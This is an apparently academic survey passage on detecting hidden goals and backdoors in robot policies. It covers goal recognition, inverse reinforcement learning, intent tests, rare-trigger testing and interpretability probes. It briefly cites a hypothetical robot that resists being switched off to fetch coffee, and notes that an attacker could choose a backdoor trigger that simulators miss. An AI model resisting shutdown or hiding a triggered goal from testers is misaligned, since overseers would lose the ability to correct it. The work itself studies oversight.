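*GRAIL* (2026) trains a separate imitation policy on demonstrations of each candidate goal. It then scores a new movement against every policy and picks the goal whose policy fits best. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) uses a single learned model of trajectories. For each candidate goal, the model refines random noise into a plausible path, which the method steers toward the movement seen so far. The method then uses Bayes' rule to convert the results into probabilities. Anschel and Keren designed it for ambiguous early stretches of a path, where knowing how agents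 usually move matters most.

Some actions reveal more about a robot's goal than any stretch of its path. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* describes recognizing goals by landmarks, which are actions that any agent pursuing a given goal must eventually take. The observer counts how many of each goal's landmarks the agent has already completed. Gripping the mug is a landmark for "mug on the shelf" but not for "tins in the basket", so it is strong evidence for the first goal as soon as the fingers close. The path gives weaker evidence, but earlier, while there is still time to stop the arm.

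### How evidence adds up

Evidence is easiest to add up when measured as the change in the natural logarithm of the odds, in units called nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the tin example, the move from (0, 30) to (2, 45) added 1.26 nats in favour of the right-hand tin.

Suppose that two goals lead to slightly different movements, and that each step adds *D* nats on average in favour of the true one. If the odds start even, an error rate of one in a thousand requires odds of about 1,000 to 1, which is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The number of steps needed is therefore about

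*n* = 6.9 / *D*

At *D* = 0.02, that comes to 345 steps. If each step is one query to the policy and queries come every half second, the observer needs almost three minutes of movement. This is an average, so some rollouts would take longer.

The observer should also assign a hidden goal a low starting probability. If only one policy in a thousand has the goal, the observer needs 6.9 nats of evidence to bring the odds to even and another 6.9 to reach 1,000 to 1, which doubles the number of steps required to about 690.

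If *D* is zero in the situations the observer sees, no number of steps is enough to tell the policies apart. This is the case for the two policies that use the same bin whenever the user is in the room.

Errors in the model of movement accumulate too. If the observer has misjudged how the robot usually reaches, and the mistake favours the wrong goal by an average of 0.02 nats per step, the calculation gives odds of 1,000 to 1 for the wrong goal after the same 345 steps. A very high probability after a long observation is therefore reliable only if the assumptions about how the robot moves are accurate.

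### From destinations to rewards

A list of destinations can't easily express a preference such as "deliver the tins, but pass the mug on the way if that doesn't make the trip longer". Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a whole reward function instead. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with the policy's behaviour and looking for a reward that would explain it.

Many rewards usually explain the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three causes:

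- A reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with anything the agent does.
- Adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change what the agent should do. It is like counting in cents instead of dollars.
- Two rewards that really differ may still lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the observer is watching.

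The difference between cents and dollars is harmless, but the last cause matters for hidden goals. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. This behavior fits the obvious explanation, that only *x* is rewarded, but it also fits a smaller reward at a second square, *y*, that lies on a shortest path to *x*. The agent would collect the reward at *y* without making a detour.

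The agent's behaviour in mazes with different walls can separate these explanations. In Amin and Singh's example, the agent does value *y*, and it prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four. They prove that an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state can identify a reward as precisely as desired, apart from the choice of units, as long as the reward isn't constant. The number of environments required grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. They also simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on the square where it was least accurate.

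### What even perfect data leave open

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes is easier to read than a perfect one. Perfect behaviour shows only which action is best. If the agent picks worse actions less often the worse they are, the frequencies also show by how much one action beats another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an agent of this noisy kind and worked out exactly which rewards fit its policy *π*. Choose any function *v* that gives each state a number. Then the reward

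*f*(*s*, *a*) = *λ* ln *π*(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* E[*v*(*s*′)]

produces that policy. As before, *γ* is the discount factor and *s*′ is the next state, while *λ* sets how noisy the agent is. Every reward that fits has this form.

With 100 states and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers, but the policy supplies only 300 independent ones, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining 100 are the values of *v*, one for each state, and the robot's behaviour doesn't constrain them.

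Suppose a robot's reward has nothing to do with mugs, *γ* is 0.99, and we raise *v* by 10 in the state where the robot is holding a mug. The new reward is 9.9 lower when the robot picks up the mug, 0.1 higher for every step it keeps holding it, and 10 higher when it puts it down. If the robot puts the mug down on the next step, the discounted increase is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, which cancels the decrease. The changes cancel however long the robot holds the mug, so its behaviour stays the same. An analyst who found this reward might conclude that the robot dislikes picking up mugs, when it is indifferent.

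The problem remains for robots, which move through continuous positions rather than a list of states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. In a fixed environment, behaviour still determines the reward only up to adjustments of this kind and arbitrary changes to the reward in situations that never occur.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) catalogues which reward functions remain possible given different kinds of data about an agent, assuming unlimited data of each kind. More reward functions fit the behaviour of a perfectly optimal agent than that of a noisy one. Recordings of the optimal agent fit more reward functions than its full policy does, because the agent may never visit some states it could reach, and the recordings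 put almost no constraint on the reward in those states.

Skalse and colleagues also allow the reward to depend on an action's outcome, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose a robot tosses a tin that is equally likely to land in the left or right bin. A reward of 1 for the left bin and 0 for the right gives the toss an average reward of 0.5, and so does the opposite reward. Seeing the robot choose to toss the tin therefore tells an observer about the average reward, but not which bin the robot prefers.

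### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues prove that a noisy agent's policies in two sufficiently different environments determine its reward, apart from an added constant, if the reward is the same in both.

The mug example shows why this works. If the mug is bolted to the table, the grasping action no longer leads to holding it. A robot that is indifferent to mugs will try the grasp as readily as before. Under the adjusted reward, the grasp still carries a penalty of 9.9, but the robot never receives the reward that used to offset it, so it will try much less often. The two rewards fitted the same behaviour only because the adjustments matched where each action led.

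"Sufficiently different" has a precise meaning in the theorem. Take one adjustment *w* for the first environment and another, *w̃*, for the second. The environments pass if the equation

*w*(*s*) − *γ* E[*w*(*s*′)] = *w̃*(*s*) − *γ̃* Ẽ[*w̃*(*s*′)]

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the adjustments is the same in every state. The symbols with tildes belong to the second environment. There is one equation for each state and action but only two unknowns for each state, so the condition usually holds if the actions have varied enough effects. If the environments barely differ, it may hold on paper while small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

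The theorem assumes the observer knows the complete policy in both environments, the effects of every action, the discount factor and the amount of noise. It also assumes the reward depends only on the state and the action. When Skalse and colleagues let the reward also depend on the outcome, they found that a reward learned in one environment may be essentially unconstrained wherever a new environment works differently. If the toss always lands in the left bin in the new kitchen, the two rewards that both averaged 0.5 now give 1 and 0.

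The choice of environments matters as well as the number of environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. Feedback from the first layout is enough to recover a reward that works in both. Even unlimited feedback from the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. An investigator who can change the robot's situation should therefore choose changes that would make the robot act differently depending on which of the suspected goals it has.

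### Measuring goal-directedness

IRL looks for the reward that best explains a policy, and it will return one even if the policy isn't pursuing anything. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a way to measure how good the explanation is. Their maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) compares two predictions of the policy's actions. One comes from a model agent that pursues a given utility function *U*, a number for each outcome, and is otherwise as random as possible. The other treats every action as equally likely. With *k* actions to choose from at each decision,

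MEG<sub>U</sub>(*π*) = max<sub>*β*</sub> E[ Σ ( ln *π*<sub>*β*</sub>(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*k*) ) ]

Here *π*<sub>*β*</sub> is the model agent, and *β* again sets how strongly it favours better actions. The sum is over the decisions, and the average is over the real policy's actions. Choosing the best *β* allows an incompetent agent to still count as goal-directed.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and can go either way. If it always goes to the cheese, the model agent predicts every move with certainty, while random guessing would give each move a probability of one half. The score is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the score falls to 0.19 nats, and if it moves at random, the score is zero.

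MEG therefore measures the evidence that a policy is optimising *U* instead of acting at random, and this evidence grows with the number of decisions. Suppose a user asks a robot ten times for the left or right bin, chosen at random, and the robot always obeys. MEG is then 6.9 nats, the same as in the thousand-to-one calculation. Easy goals score lower because a random policy would often achieve them too. The score doesn't depend on whether the policy seeks or avoids an outcome, so a mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69.

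When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a whole class of utility functions and report the highest score. This could show that a robot's behaviour is organised around where the mug ends up, even if nobody had guessed which place it preferred. But the investigator has to include the mug's position among the variables. If a policy pursues something nobody measured, the score may be misleadingly low, and the researchers warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't rule it out. To compute MEG, the investigator must also be able to run different policies in the environment, and so far the team has tested it only in a small grid world.

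### A goal that nobody listed

If the hand in the two-tin example moves straight from (0, 0) to (30, 45), it ends up 29.2 cm from the right-hand tin and 38.1 cm from the left-hand one. With only the tins on the list of possible goals, the formula gives the right-hand tin a probability of 0.9999, even though this route to that tin is 23 cm longer than the direct one. There is also a mug at (40, 60), on the line the hand has been following. Adding the mug to the list lowers the right-hand tin's probability to about one in ten billion.

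The formula goes wrong because it only compares the listed goals with one another. People seem to handle this better. Dragan and Srinivasa found that when a path became too strange, people were more likely to believe that the robot wasn't going for any of the objects. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) builds some of this caution into a formula that gives less confident estimates when an agent's behaviour looks inefficient. A monitor could also raise an alarm when the path looks wasteful even for the listed goal that fits it best, though a detour around an obstacle the monitor had missed would trigger the same alarm. Either approach can indicate that a goal is missing from the list, but can't identify it.

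A longer list of possible goals helps only up to a point. A kitchen with 20 objects and ten places to put each one has 200 simple goals, many of which share most of their paths. A robot would move the same way for "tins in the basket" as for "tins in the basket, then the mug on the shelf" until both tins are in. *GRAIL* would also need demonstrations of every goal, and people don't record them for goals they don't suspect.

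IRL replaces the list with a model of how rewards lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no such model will ever describe human behaviour perfectly. A robot policy is easier to study because engineers can run it as often as they like, but a policy that has learned shortcuts from demonstrations may not behave like a noisy optimiser of any reward.

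Allowing every possible reward doesn't solve the problem, because any behaviour perfectly fits a reward for doing exactly that. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding the policy's own actions from the variables the utility function can use. Someone still has to choose those variables, which requires guessing what a hidden goal might be about.

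## Testing for intent by changing the situation

An investigator who suspects a hidden goal can run a counterfactual test, which puts the policy in a deliberately changed situation to see which outcome its behaviour tracks. Researchers did this by moving the coin in CoinRun and by asking for different objects in LIBERO-CF. Such a test is less ambitious than recovering a whole reward from several environments, because it examines one suspected outcome at a time. The investigator still needs a rule for deciding when the results count as evidence of intent.

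### A definition that needs no words

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule for deciding which outcomes an agent intended. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that outcome been guaranteed under it. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

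The same comparison works with numbers. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 if a mug ends up on the shelf and a penalty of 0.3 for making the trip, and it knocks a spoon off the counter on the way. Making the trip is worth 0.7, and staying put is worth 0. If the mug will reach the shelf either way, staying put is worth 1, which is more than 0.7, so the robot intended to get the mug there. If only the spoon's fall is certain, staying put is still worth 0 and the robot would still make the trip, so the fall was a side effect.

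In general, the agent follows a policy *π* and could have followed another policy *π̂*. It intended a set of outcomes *Y* if

E<sub>*π*</sub>[*U*] ≤ E<sub>*π̂*</sub>[*U*, with *Y* fixed as it would be under *π*]

where *U* is the agent's total utility. *Y* must also be as small as possible. Otherwise "mug on the shelf and spoon on the floor" would pass the test too.

Sometimes *Y* has to contain more than one outcome. Suppose the mug on the shelf is worth 0.5, a clear counter is worth another 0.5, and the trip still subtracts 0.3, so making the trip is worth 0.7. Guaranteeing either outcome alone raises the value of staying put to only 0.5, so the robot still goes. Guaranteeing both raises it to 1, so the robot stays, which shows that it intended both. An investigator who guaranteed only one outcome at a time would see the robot make the trip every time and might wrongly conclude that it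 intended neither.

The definition also covers means to an end. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that gets beans, runs the espresso machine and resists being switched off, all in order to fetch coffee. It intends each of these steps, because it would skip any step that was going to happen anyway.

### Beliefs and behaviour

Intent depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues borrow a philosopher's example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, nervously loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. The subjective version of the definition therefore takes its utilities and probabilities from the agent's own model of the world.

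Investigators usually can't read such a model from a neural network, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. The investigator fixes an outcome in the real environment and observes whether the policy acts differently. If so, the policy behaviourally intended the outcome. The test requires no knowledge of the policy's utility function.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree under two conditions. The policy must maximise its expected utility after every possible change to the environment, and it must choose its original behaviour over the alternative only when the original is strictly better. The second condition rules out a robot that keeps making a pointless trip because the trip does not lower its expected utility.

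Current VLAs are far from meeting the first condition, since many reach for the wrong object after a small change to the scene. A policy that follows a learned shortcut may behave the same way even when the outcome rewarded in training is already certain. The behavioural test would then detect no intent, though the policy might still produce that outcome reliably in familiar kitchens.

### Testing the robot with the mug

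Suppose the kitchen robot puts both tins in the basket and then carries the mug from the counter to the shelf. An investigator suspects that the robot's goal is to have a mug on the shelf, but also considers that its goal might be to have a clear counter.

To guarantee the first outcome, the investigator can leave the mug on the counter and put a second, identical mug on the shelf beforehand. This is a better test than moving the original mug to the shelf, because with no mug to pick up from the counter, the robot would move differently whatever its goal was. To guarantee a clear counter instead, the investigator can move the original mug to a table and leave the shelf empty. A capable policy should then behave as follows.

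| What explains the behaviour | Second mug already on the shelf | Only mug moved to a table |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of a mug on the shelf | Leaves the counter mug alone | Fetches the mug from the table |
| Goal of a clear counter | Carries the counter mug away | Leaves the mug on the table |
| Habit of repeating one movement | Carries the counter mug away | Reaches for the empty spot on the counter |

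Moving the only mug to a table distinguishes between all three explanations. Adding a second mug does not, because a robot that clears counters and a robot that repeats a habit would both still carry away the mug on the counter.

The second mug also leaves the exact goal unclear, because a robot that wants every mug on the shelf would carry the counter mug away too. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes this point about the mouse that MacDermott and colleagues used to illustrate their measure of goal-directedness. The mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and each further test leaves finer distinctions open. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property and that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system.

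Their argument is a persuasive objection to any claim to have found the one true description of a goal, but a developer deciding whether to release the robot doesn't need one. Whether the goal is described as "this mug" or "every mug", the prediction is that the robot will move things nobody asked it to move. The developer can run another test if the difference matters.

### Intention quotient and scope of agency

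The behavioural test gives a yes-or-no answer, which is awkward when the movements and their results are partly random. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) presents a graded method for investigating accidents. The method starts from an event that has already happened and measures how strongly the policy was acting toward it.

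The investigator first builds a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probabilities of what follows. The investigator then marks the states in which the event has occurred. For every state *s* on the recorded trace, a program called a probabilistic model checker computes three probabilities of reaching the event:

- *P*<sub>max</sub>(*s*), under the policy most likely to reach it
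- *P*<sub>min</sub>(*s*), under the policy least likely to reach it
- *P*<sub>π</sub>(*s*), under the policy that the investigator is examining

The scope of agency is the difference that a policy could make from that state:

*σ*(*s*) = *P*<sub>max</sub>(*s*) − *P*<sub>min</sub>(*s*)

The intention quotient is the position of the actual policy within that range:

*ρ*(*s*) = (*P*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) − *P*<sub>min</sub>(*s*)) / (*P*<sub>max</sub>(*s*) − *P*<sub>min</sub>(*s*))

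A quotient of 1 means no policy would be more likely to cause the event, and a quotient of 0 means no policy would be less likely to cause it.

For a whole trace *τ*, the agency is the plain average over its states. The quotient is an average weighted by agency:

*ρ*(*τ*) = Σ *σ*(*s*)*ρ*(*s*) / Σ *σ*(*s*)

Suppose the event is "the mug reaches the shelf". After the robot has packed the tins, the best policy would achieve this with probability 0.8, the worst with probability 0 and the actual one with probability 0.6. The agency is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.75. A moment later, a person picks up the mug and heads for the shelf. The probability is now 0.95 under the best policy, 0.85 under the worst and 0.86 under the actual one, so the agency and the quotient are both 0.1. The plain average of the quotients is 0.43, but weighting them by agency gives 0.61/0.9, or 0.68, because the later moment,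 when the robot could hardly affect the outcome, counts for little.

In their experiments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues require an agency of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. They then count a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intent and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. In all other cases, the method generates counterfactual traces, which keep the main sequence of events but change the surroundings. It discards physically impossible ones, averages the results over the remaining traces and adds more until it reaches a conclusion or a preset limit.

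### The car and the pedestrian

They tried the method on a simulated car on a street 60 m long. The road was slippery, and a parked truck hid a pedestrian who stepped onto a crosswalk. The car hit the pedestrian. At each step the car could brake, accelerate or coast, and its top speed was 5 m/s. The model had about 120,000 states. For a fair comparison, they left out policies that stopped the car when no pedestrian was within 15 m.

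On the original trace, the quotient was 0.73 and the agency was only 0.18. The car behaved almost as if it were trying to hit the pedestrian, but even the best driver could have done little to prevent the collision on that road, so the result was inconclusive.

The researchers then varied where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of the car, and whether the truck blocked the view. They added traces five at a time and averaged the results over five runs.

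| Traces, including the original | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

An analysis of 21 traces, 20 of them counterfactual, took just over five minutes and produced evidence that the car had hit the pedestrian intentionally. However, the car's measured agency only just reached the threshold. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the work, describes the thresholds as arbitrary but reasonable. A court or company would have to agree on them before seeing the results.

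The researchers also compared this policy with two others that looked much like it on the original trace. One counterfactual trace with high agency was enough to separate the three. Their final quotients were 0.86 after 21 traces, 0.53 after 100 and 0.14 after 26. According to Cano Córdoba's thesis, the first policy was programmed to reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The second was a reckless driver that ignored the pedestrian, and the third was a cautious driver.

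The scores match the policies' designs. The reckless driver never got a verdict, which seems right for a policy that neither seeks nor avoids a collision. But the researchers wrote the policies and the original trace by hand, so the study shows only that the method can work when the model is exact and the answer is known. Cano Córdoba suggests comparing the scores with people's judgements of intent as a more thorough check.

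The quotient has a weakness that the definition of Ward and colleagues avoids. If Bob burns his garage with Alice's car inside, he may not intend to destroy the car, but his quotient for destroying it would still be near 1 because burning the garage is one of the best ways to do so. A situation where the car is parked down the street and Bob burns the garage anyway would reveal his lack of intent. The automatic procedure would never generate this situation because it keeps only traces that end in the event, in this case the loss of the car, so an expert would have to add it by hand.

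### Finding out what a choice depends on

An investigator can also look for the feature of the situation that drives a choice. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind did this with small simulated worlds (*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, 2020). Their simulator could rewind a rollout, change one thing and rerun it with the same random numbers. They treated the agents as black boxes, as an outside analyst would have to.

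In one simulated environment, an agent walked up a corridor and turned left or right to collect a reward. Agent A trained in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always indicated which side had the reward. Agent B trained on every combination of floor and side. In mazes like A's, both agents went left 99.6% of the time when the reward was on the left.

The researchers then chose the reward's side independently of the floor. When the reward was on the left, agent B still went left 99.6% of the time, but agent A did so only 53.6% of the time. A had been following the floor, which now matched the reward only half the time. When the researchers set the floor themselves, A's choice followed it in at least 98.7% of cases, while B's matched it about half the time.

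Another experiment tested two agents in a wide corridor, where a cue at the start showed which way to turn at the end. The agents could see only the squares next to them. One had an internal memory. The other had none and walked along one wall or the other depending on the cue, so its position served as a reminder. Without interference, both nearly always reached the correct end. When pushed to the opposite wall partway through, the agent with a memory still did so 99.6% of the time, but the other agent's success fell to 10.7% with one cue and 0.4% with the other. On a real robot, an investigator could nudge the arm halfway through a reach and see whether it returns to the same object.

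In a third world, a reward sat behind a door that was sometimes locked, and the agent could pick up a key. The key is unnecessary when the door is open, so leaving the door open is close to the test that Ward and colleagues propose. An agent trained with both open and closed doors took the key 99.8% of the time when the door was closed and 51.3% of the time when it was open. An agent trained only with closed doors took the key 99.6% of the time even when the door was open.

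Someone who saw only the open-door rollouts might suspect that the second agent had a hidden goal of collecting keys. A simpler explanation is that its training never gave it a reason to leave the key behind. The robot that carries off the mug after packing the tins could have a similar history, so its developers should check the demonstrations before concluding that it has a hidden goal.

### Models, beliefs and hypotheses

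These methods need either a simulator or a kitchen that someone can rearrange and reset. The method of Cano Córdoba and colleagues also needs a model that contains everything relevant to the event, and a policy expressed in that model's states and actions.

Déletang and colleagues used a single recorded rollout of an unknown agent to estimate what it would have done in a different situation. In the rollout, only the gate to the right-hand room was open, and the agent took a red reward from that room. They calculated a 99.2% chance that it would also have chosen red if the left gate had been open instead. The calculation assumed that every agent prefers either red or green, and it used data from trained agents of both types. If the unknown agent had a backdoor that neither reference agent shared, the calculation could assign a high probability to the wrong prediction.

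Even with a perfect simulator, a test for intent can give the wrong answer if the tester doesn't know what the policy believes. Cano Córdoba describes a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80. It speeds up in every slow zone and would score as intentionally speeding, although it is trying to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba argues that the score is still useful for accountability, because other road users face the same danger either way. It is less useful to an engineer who needs to know whether to fix the camera system or retrain the driving policy.

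Changing the situation can also change what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues think the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, putting a second mug on the shelf could lead a policy to treat the shelf as the place where mugs belong.

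The investigator must also name the suspected outcome before the test. Déletang and colleagues call finding the right hypotheses and experiments the main challenge of their approach. In their maze, it was obvious that the floor might matter. But a kitchen can easily have 200 simple goals to test, and ten two-minute rollouts for each would take about 67 hours. Those tests would still miss combinations of outcomes and anything the investigator hasn't thought of.

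### Missing a rare trigger

A policy with a backdoor may behave well in every test that lacks the trigger. If the trigger appears in a fraction *p* of scenes, the chance that *n* independent scenes include it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a trigger appears in one scene in a thousand, a test of 1,000 scenes has a 37% chance (0.999<sup>1,000</sup>) of never including it. A 95% chance of including it at least once requires about 2,995 scenes, or about 100 hours of testing at two minutes per scene. The number of scenes needed is roughly 3/*p*, where *p* is the fraction of scenes that contain the trigger. A trigger that appears in one scene in a million would therefore require about 3 million scenes, or more than 11 years of continuous testing on one robot.

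A test scene can also contain the trigger without revealing the goal. If the backdoor activates only half the time when the trigger is present, testers need about 5,990 scenes instead of 2,995, and someone still has to notice what the robot did. The scenes must also be independent. If the trigger is a blue mug and the test kitchen has none, no number of rollouts there will reveal it. An attacker could choose a trigger that a simulator doesn't reproduce, such as a particular reflection on a real countertop.

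### Adapting the tests to a VLA

A model checker can't compute the three probabilities exactly for a VLA, because a VLA receives camera images and nobody can list all the states of a kitchen. An investigator could estimate *P*<sub>π</sub> by running the policy many times from the same starting point. With 50 rollouts, a measured rate of 48% would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

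*P*<sub>max</sub> is harder, because the best possible policy may be far more skilful than the VLA. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its own capabilities. Suppose a VLA gets the mug onto the shelf in 60% of rollouts when a user asks for that and in 48% when nobody does, and that the lowest possible rate is zero. Its quotient is 0.48 relative to a perfect policy, which is inconclusive, but 0.48/0.60 = 0.8 relative to its own ability, which counts as evidence of intent.

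This adjustment keeps clumsiness from hiding a goal, but it relies on the VLA following the request. The policies that Fang and colleagues tested often did the scene's original task instead. Their success rate on requested tasks would therefore understate what they can do and inflate the quotient.

The investigator also has to change the images convincingly. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this for driving VLAs that write a reason before they act. They took an object the model had named in its reasoning, such as a stopped truck, and located it in every relevant frame from every camera that showed it. An image editor then removed the object along with its shadow and reflections. The researchers corrected the outlines by hand and rejected edits that left clues, such as the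 red glow of a removed car's tail lights. They then ran the model again on the edited frames, changing nothing else, including the random seeds.

The new reasoning no longer mentioned the removed object, but the planned path did not always match that reasoning. Even without edits, the model Alpamayo-1.5 planned a path toward the side it had named in only 71 of 155 scenes, so behaviour still needs testing when a model writes out its reasons.

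Manalu and colleagues only had to edit recorded frames and compare the planned paths. A household rollout involves hundreds of queries to the policy, and each movement changes what the cameras see next, so an investigator would need a realistic simulator or would have to rearrange the real kitchen. If the policy starts each chunk from random noise, reusing the same noise makes single chunks comparable, but small differences still grow over a rollout, so the investigator should compare many rollouts in each situation.

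An unfamiliar image can also break a policy's behaviour without revealing anything about its goal. In *DeRail* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT still reached for the correct object after a change to its instruction, but after a change to its visual input the gripper drifted to the right or moved erratically. Under Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, these movements would count as adapting to the change and therefore as a sign of intent.

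Manalu and colleagues handled a similar problem in text by comparing each change of meaning with a harmless paraphrase. In the mug example, an investigator could put a bowl on the shelf in some rollouts and a second mug in others. If the robot leaves the counter mug alone only when the shelf already holds a mug, and still packs the tins competently, this suggests that its goal is to have a mug on the shelf, rather than that it is simply confused. If the bowl has the same effect, the robot may be reacting to a crowded shelf.

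## Finding a goal in the policy's internal activity

Behavioural tests can miss a goal if its trigger never appears during testing. An investigator with access to the policy's network can also examine the numbers that make up its internal activity. If the policy represents a goal, these numbers should encode it. But the policy may not represent one, because it could reliably carry mugs to a shelf through learned reactions, without representing the outcome internally.

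### Reading a quantity with a probe

The linear probe that estimated a robot's progress computed a single weighted sum of one layer's activity. A probe that chooses between several answers computes one sum for each possible answer *k* from the activity *h*:

score<sub>*k*</sub> = *w*<sub>*k*</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>*k*</sub>

The probe gives the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights *w* and constants *b* to examples with known answers, and leave the policy unchanged.

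An accurate probe shows that the policy's activity contains the information, but not that the policy uses it. Suppose one number in a robot's activity, *x*, is 1 when the instruction names the mug and 0 when it names a tin. Another number, *y*, is 1 when the arm is about to reach for the mug and 0 when it is about to reach for a tin. The motors depend only on *y*. If the robot followed its instructions in every recorded example, *x* and *y* always match in the recordings. A probe that reads only *x* then predicts every reach correctly and appears to detect the robot's goal, even though *x* has no effect on the arm.

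### Separating activity into features

A probe requires someone to choose the quantity in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns without labels. It approximates the activity as a sum of learned directions *u*<sub>*i*</sub>, called features:

*h* ≈ *c* + Σ *α*<sub>*i*</sub>*u*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *c* is a constant, and *α*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0 measures how active feature *i* is. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty, *λ* Σ *α*<sub>*i*</sub>, that keeps most features at zero.

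The penalty matters because a network can represent more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several of them. Suppose the activity is (0.6, 0.8), *c* is zero, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could combine 0.6 of the first direction with 0.8 of the second, for a penalty of 1.4*λ*, or use the third direction alone, for a penalty of *λ*. Training favours the single direction, which is more likely to correspond to one recognisable thing.

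Someone still has to find out what each feature means. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, automated this step for three VLAs. They wrote a list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next", and named a feature after a concept only if the concept was nearly always true when the feature was active. They kept the name only if it held on new episodes with a precision of at least 0.9. For OpenVLA, the new episodes included some from a task that the researchers had not used to fit the autoencoder or choose the names.

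Researchers disagree about how general these features are. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier study by Swann and others classed at most one feature in ten as general, because most responded only to a few episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to averaging the activity over a whole camera frame before separating it into features. Their own autoencoder processes each image patch, word and part of the action separately, and produced many features whose names still fit in new episodes. But even a reliable name shows only that the feature correlates with what it names, so it has the same weakness as the probe that reads *x*.

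### Changing the activity

In an intervention, the investigator changes the activity while the policy is running and records what the robot does. In the example with *x* and *y*, if the investigator changed *x* from 1 to 0, the arm would still reach for the mug, but changing *y* would send it to the tin. This comparison tests whether a represented goal causes the action, which reading the activity without changing it cannot do.

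A large enough disturbance to the internal activity will change any robot's behaviour, so investigators also need a control, usually a random change of the same size. If deleting a feature makes the arm drop everything, the feature may just be necessary for moving. The evidence for a goal is much stronger if the arm competently does what the edited activity should make it do.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

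Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, combined probes with interventions on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network was trained with reinforcement learning over 250 million moves and had no built-in planning module or simulator of the game. Networks of this type play better when they have extra time before moving, which suggests planning but could have another explanation.

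The network has three main layers. Each keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would contain, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

After each episode, the researchers labelled the squares according to what the agent had done. They then trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 from a separate set of levels. A probe for one square had only 160 weights, 32 for each answer. Because "never" was the right answer for most squares, the researchers scored the probes with macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights all five answers equally. In every layer, the probes far outperformed similar probes that received the board itself.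 The network had therefore already computed information about its future moves that a simple probe could not extract from the board.

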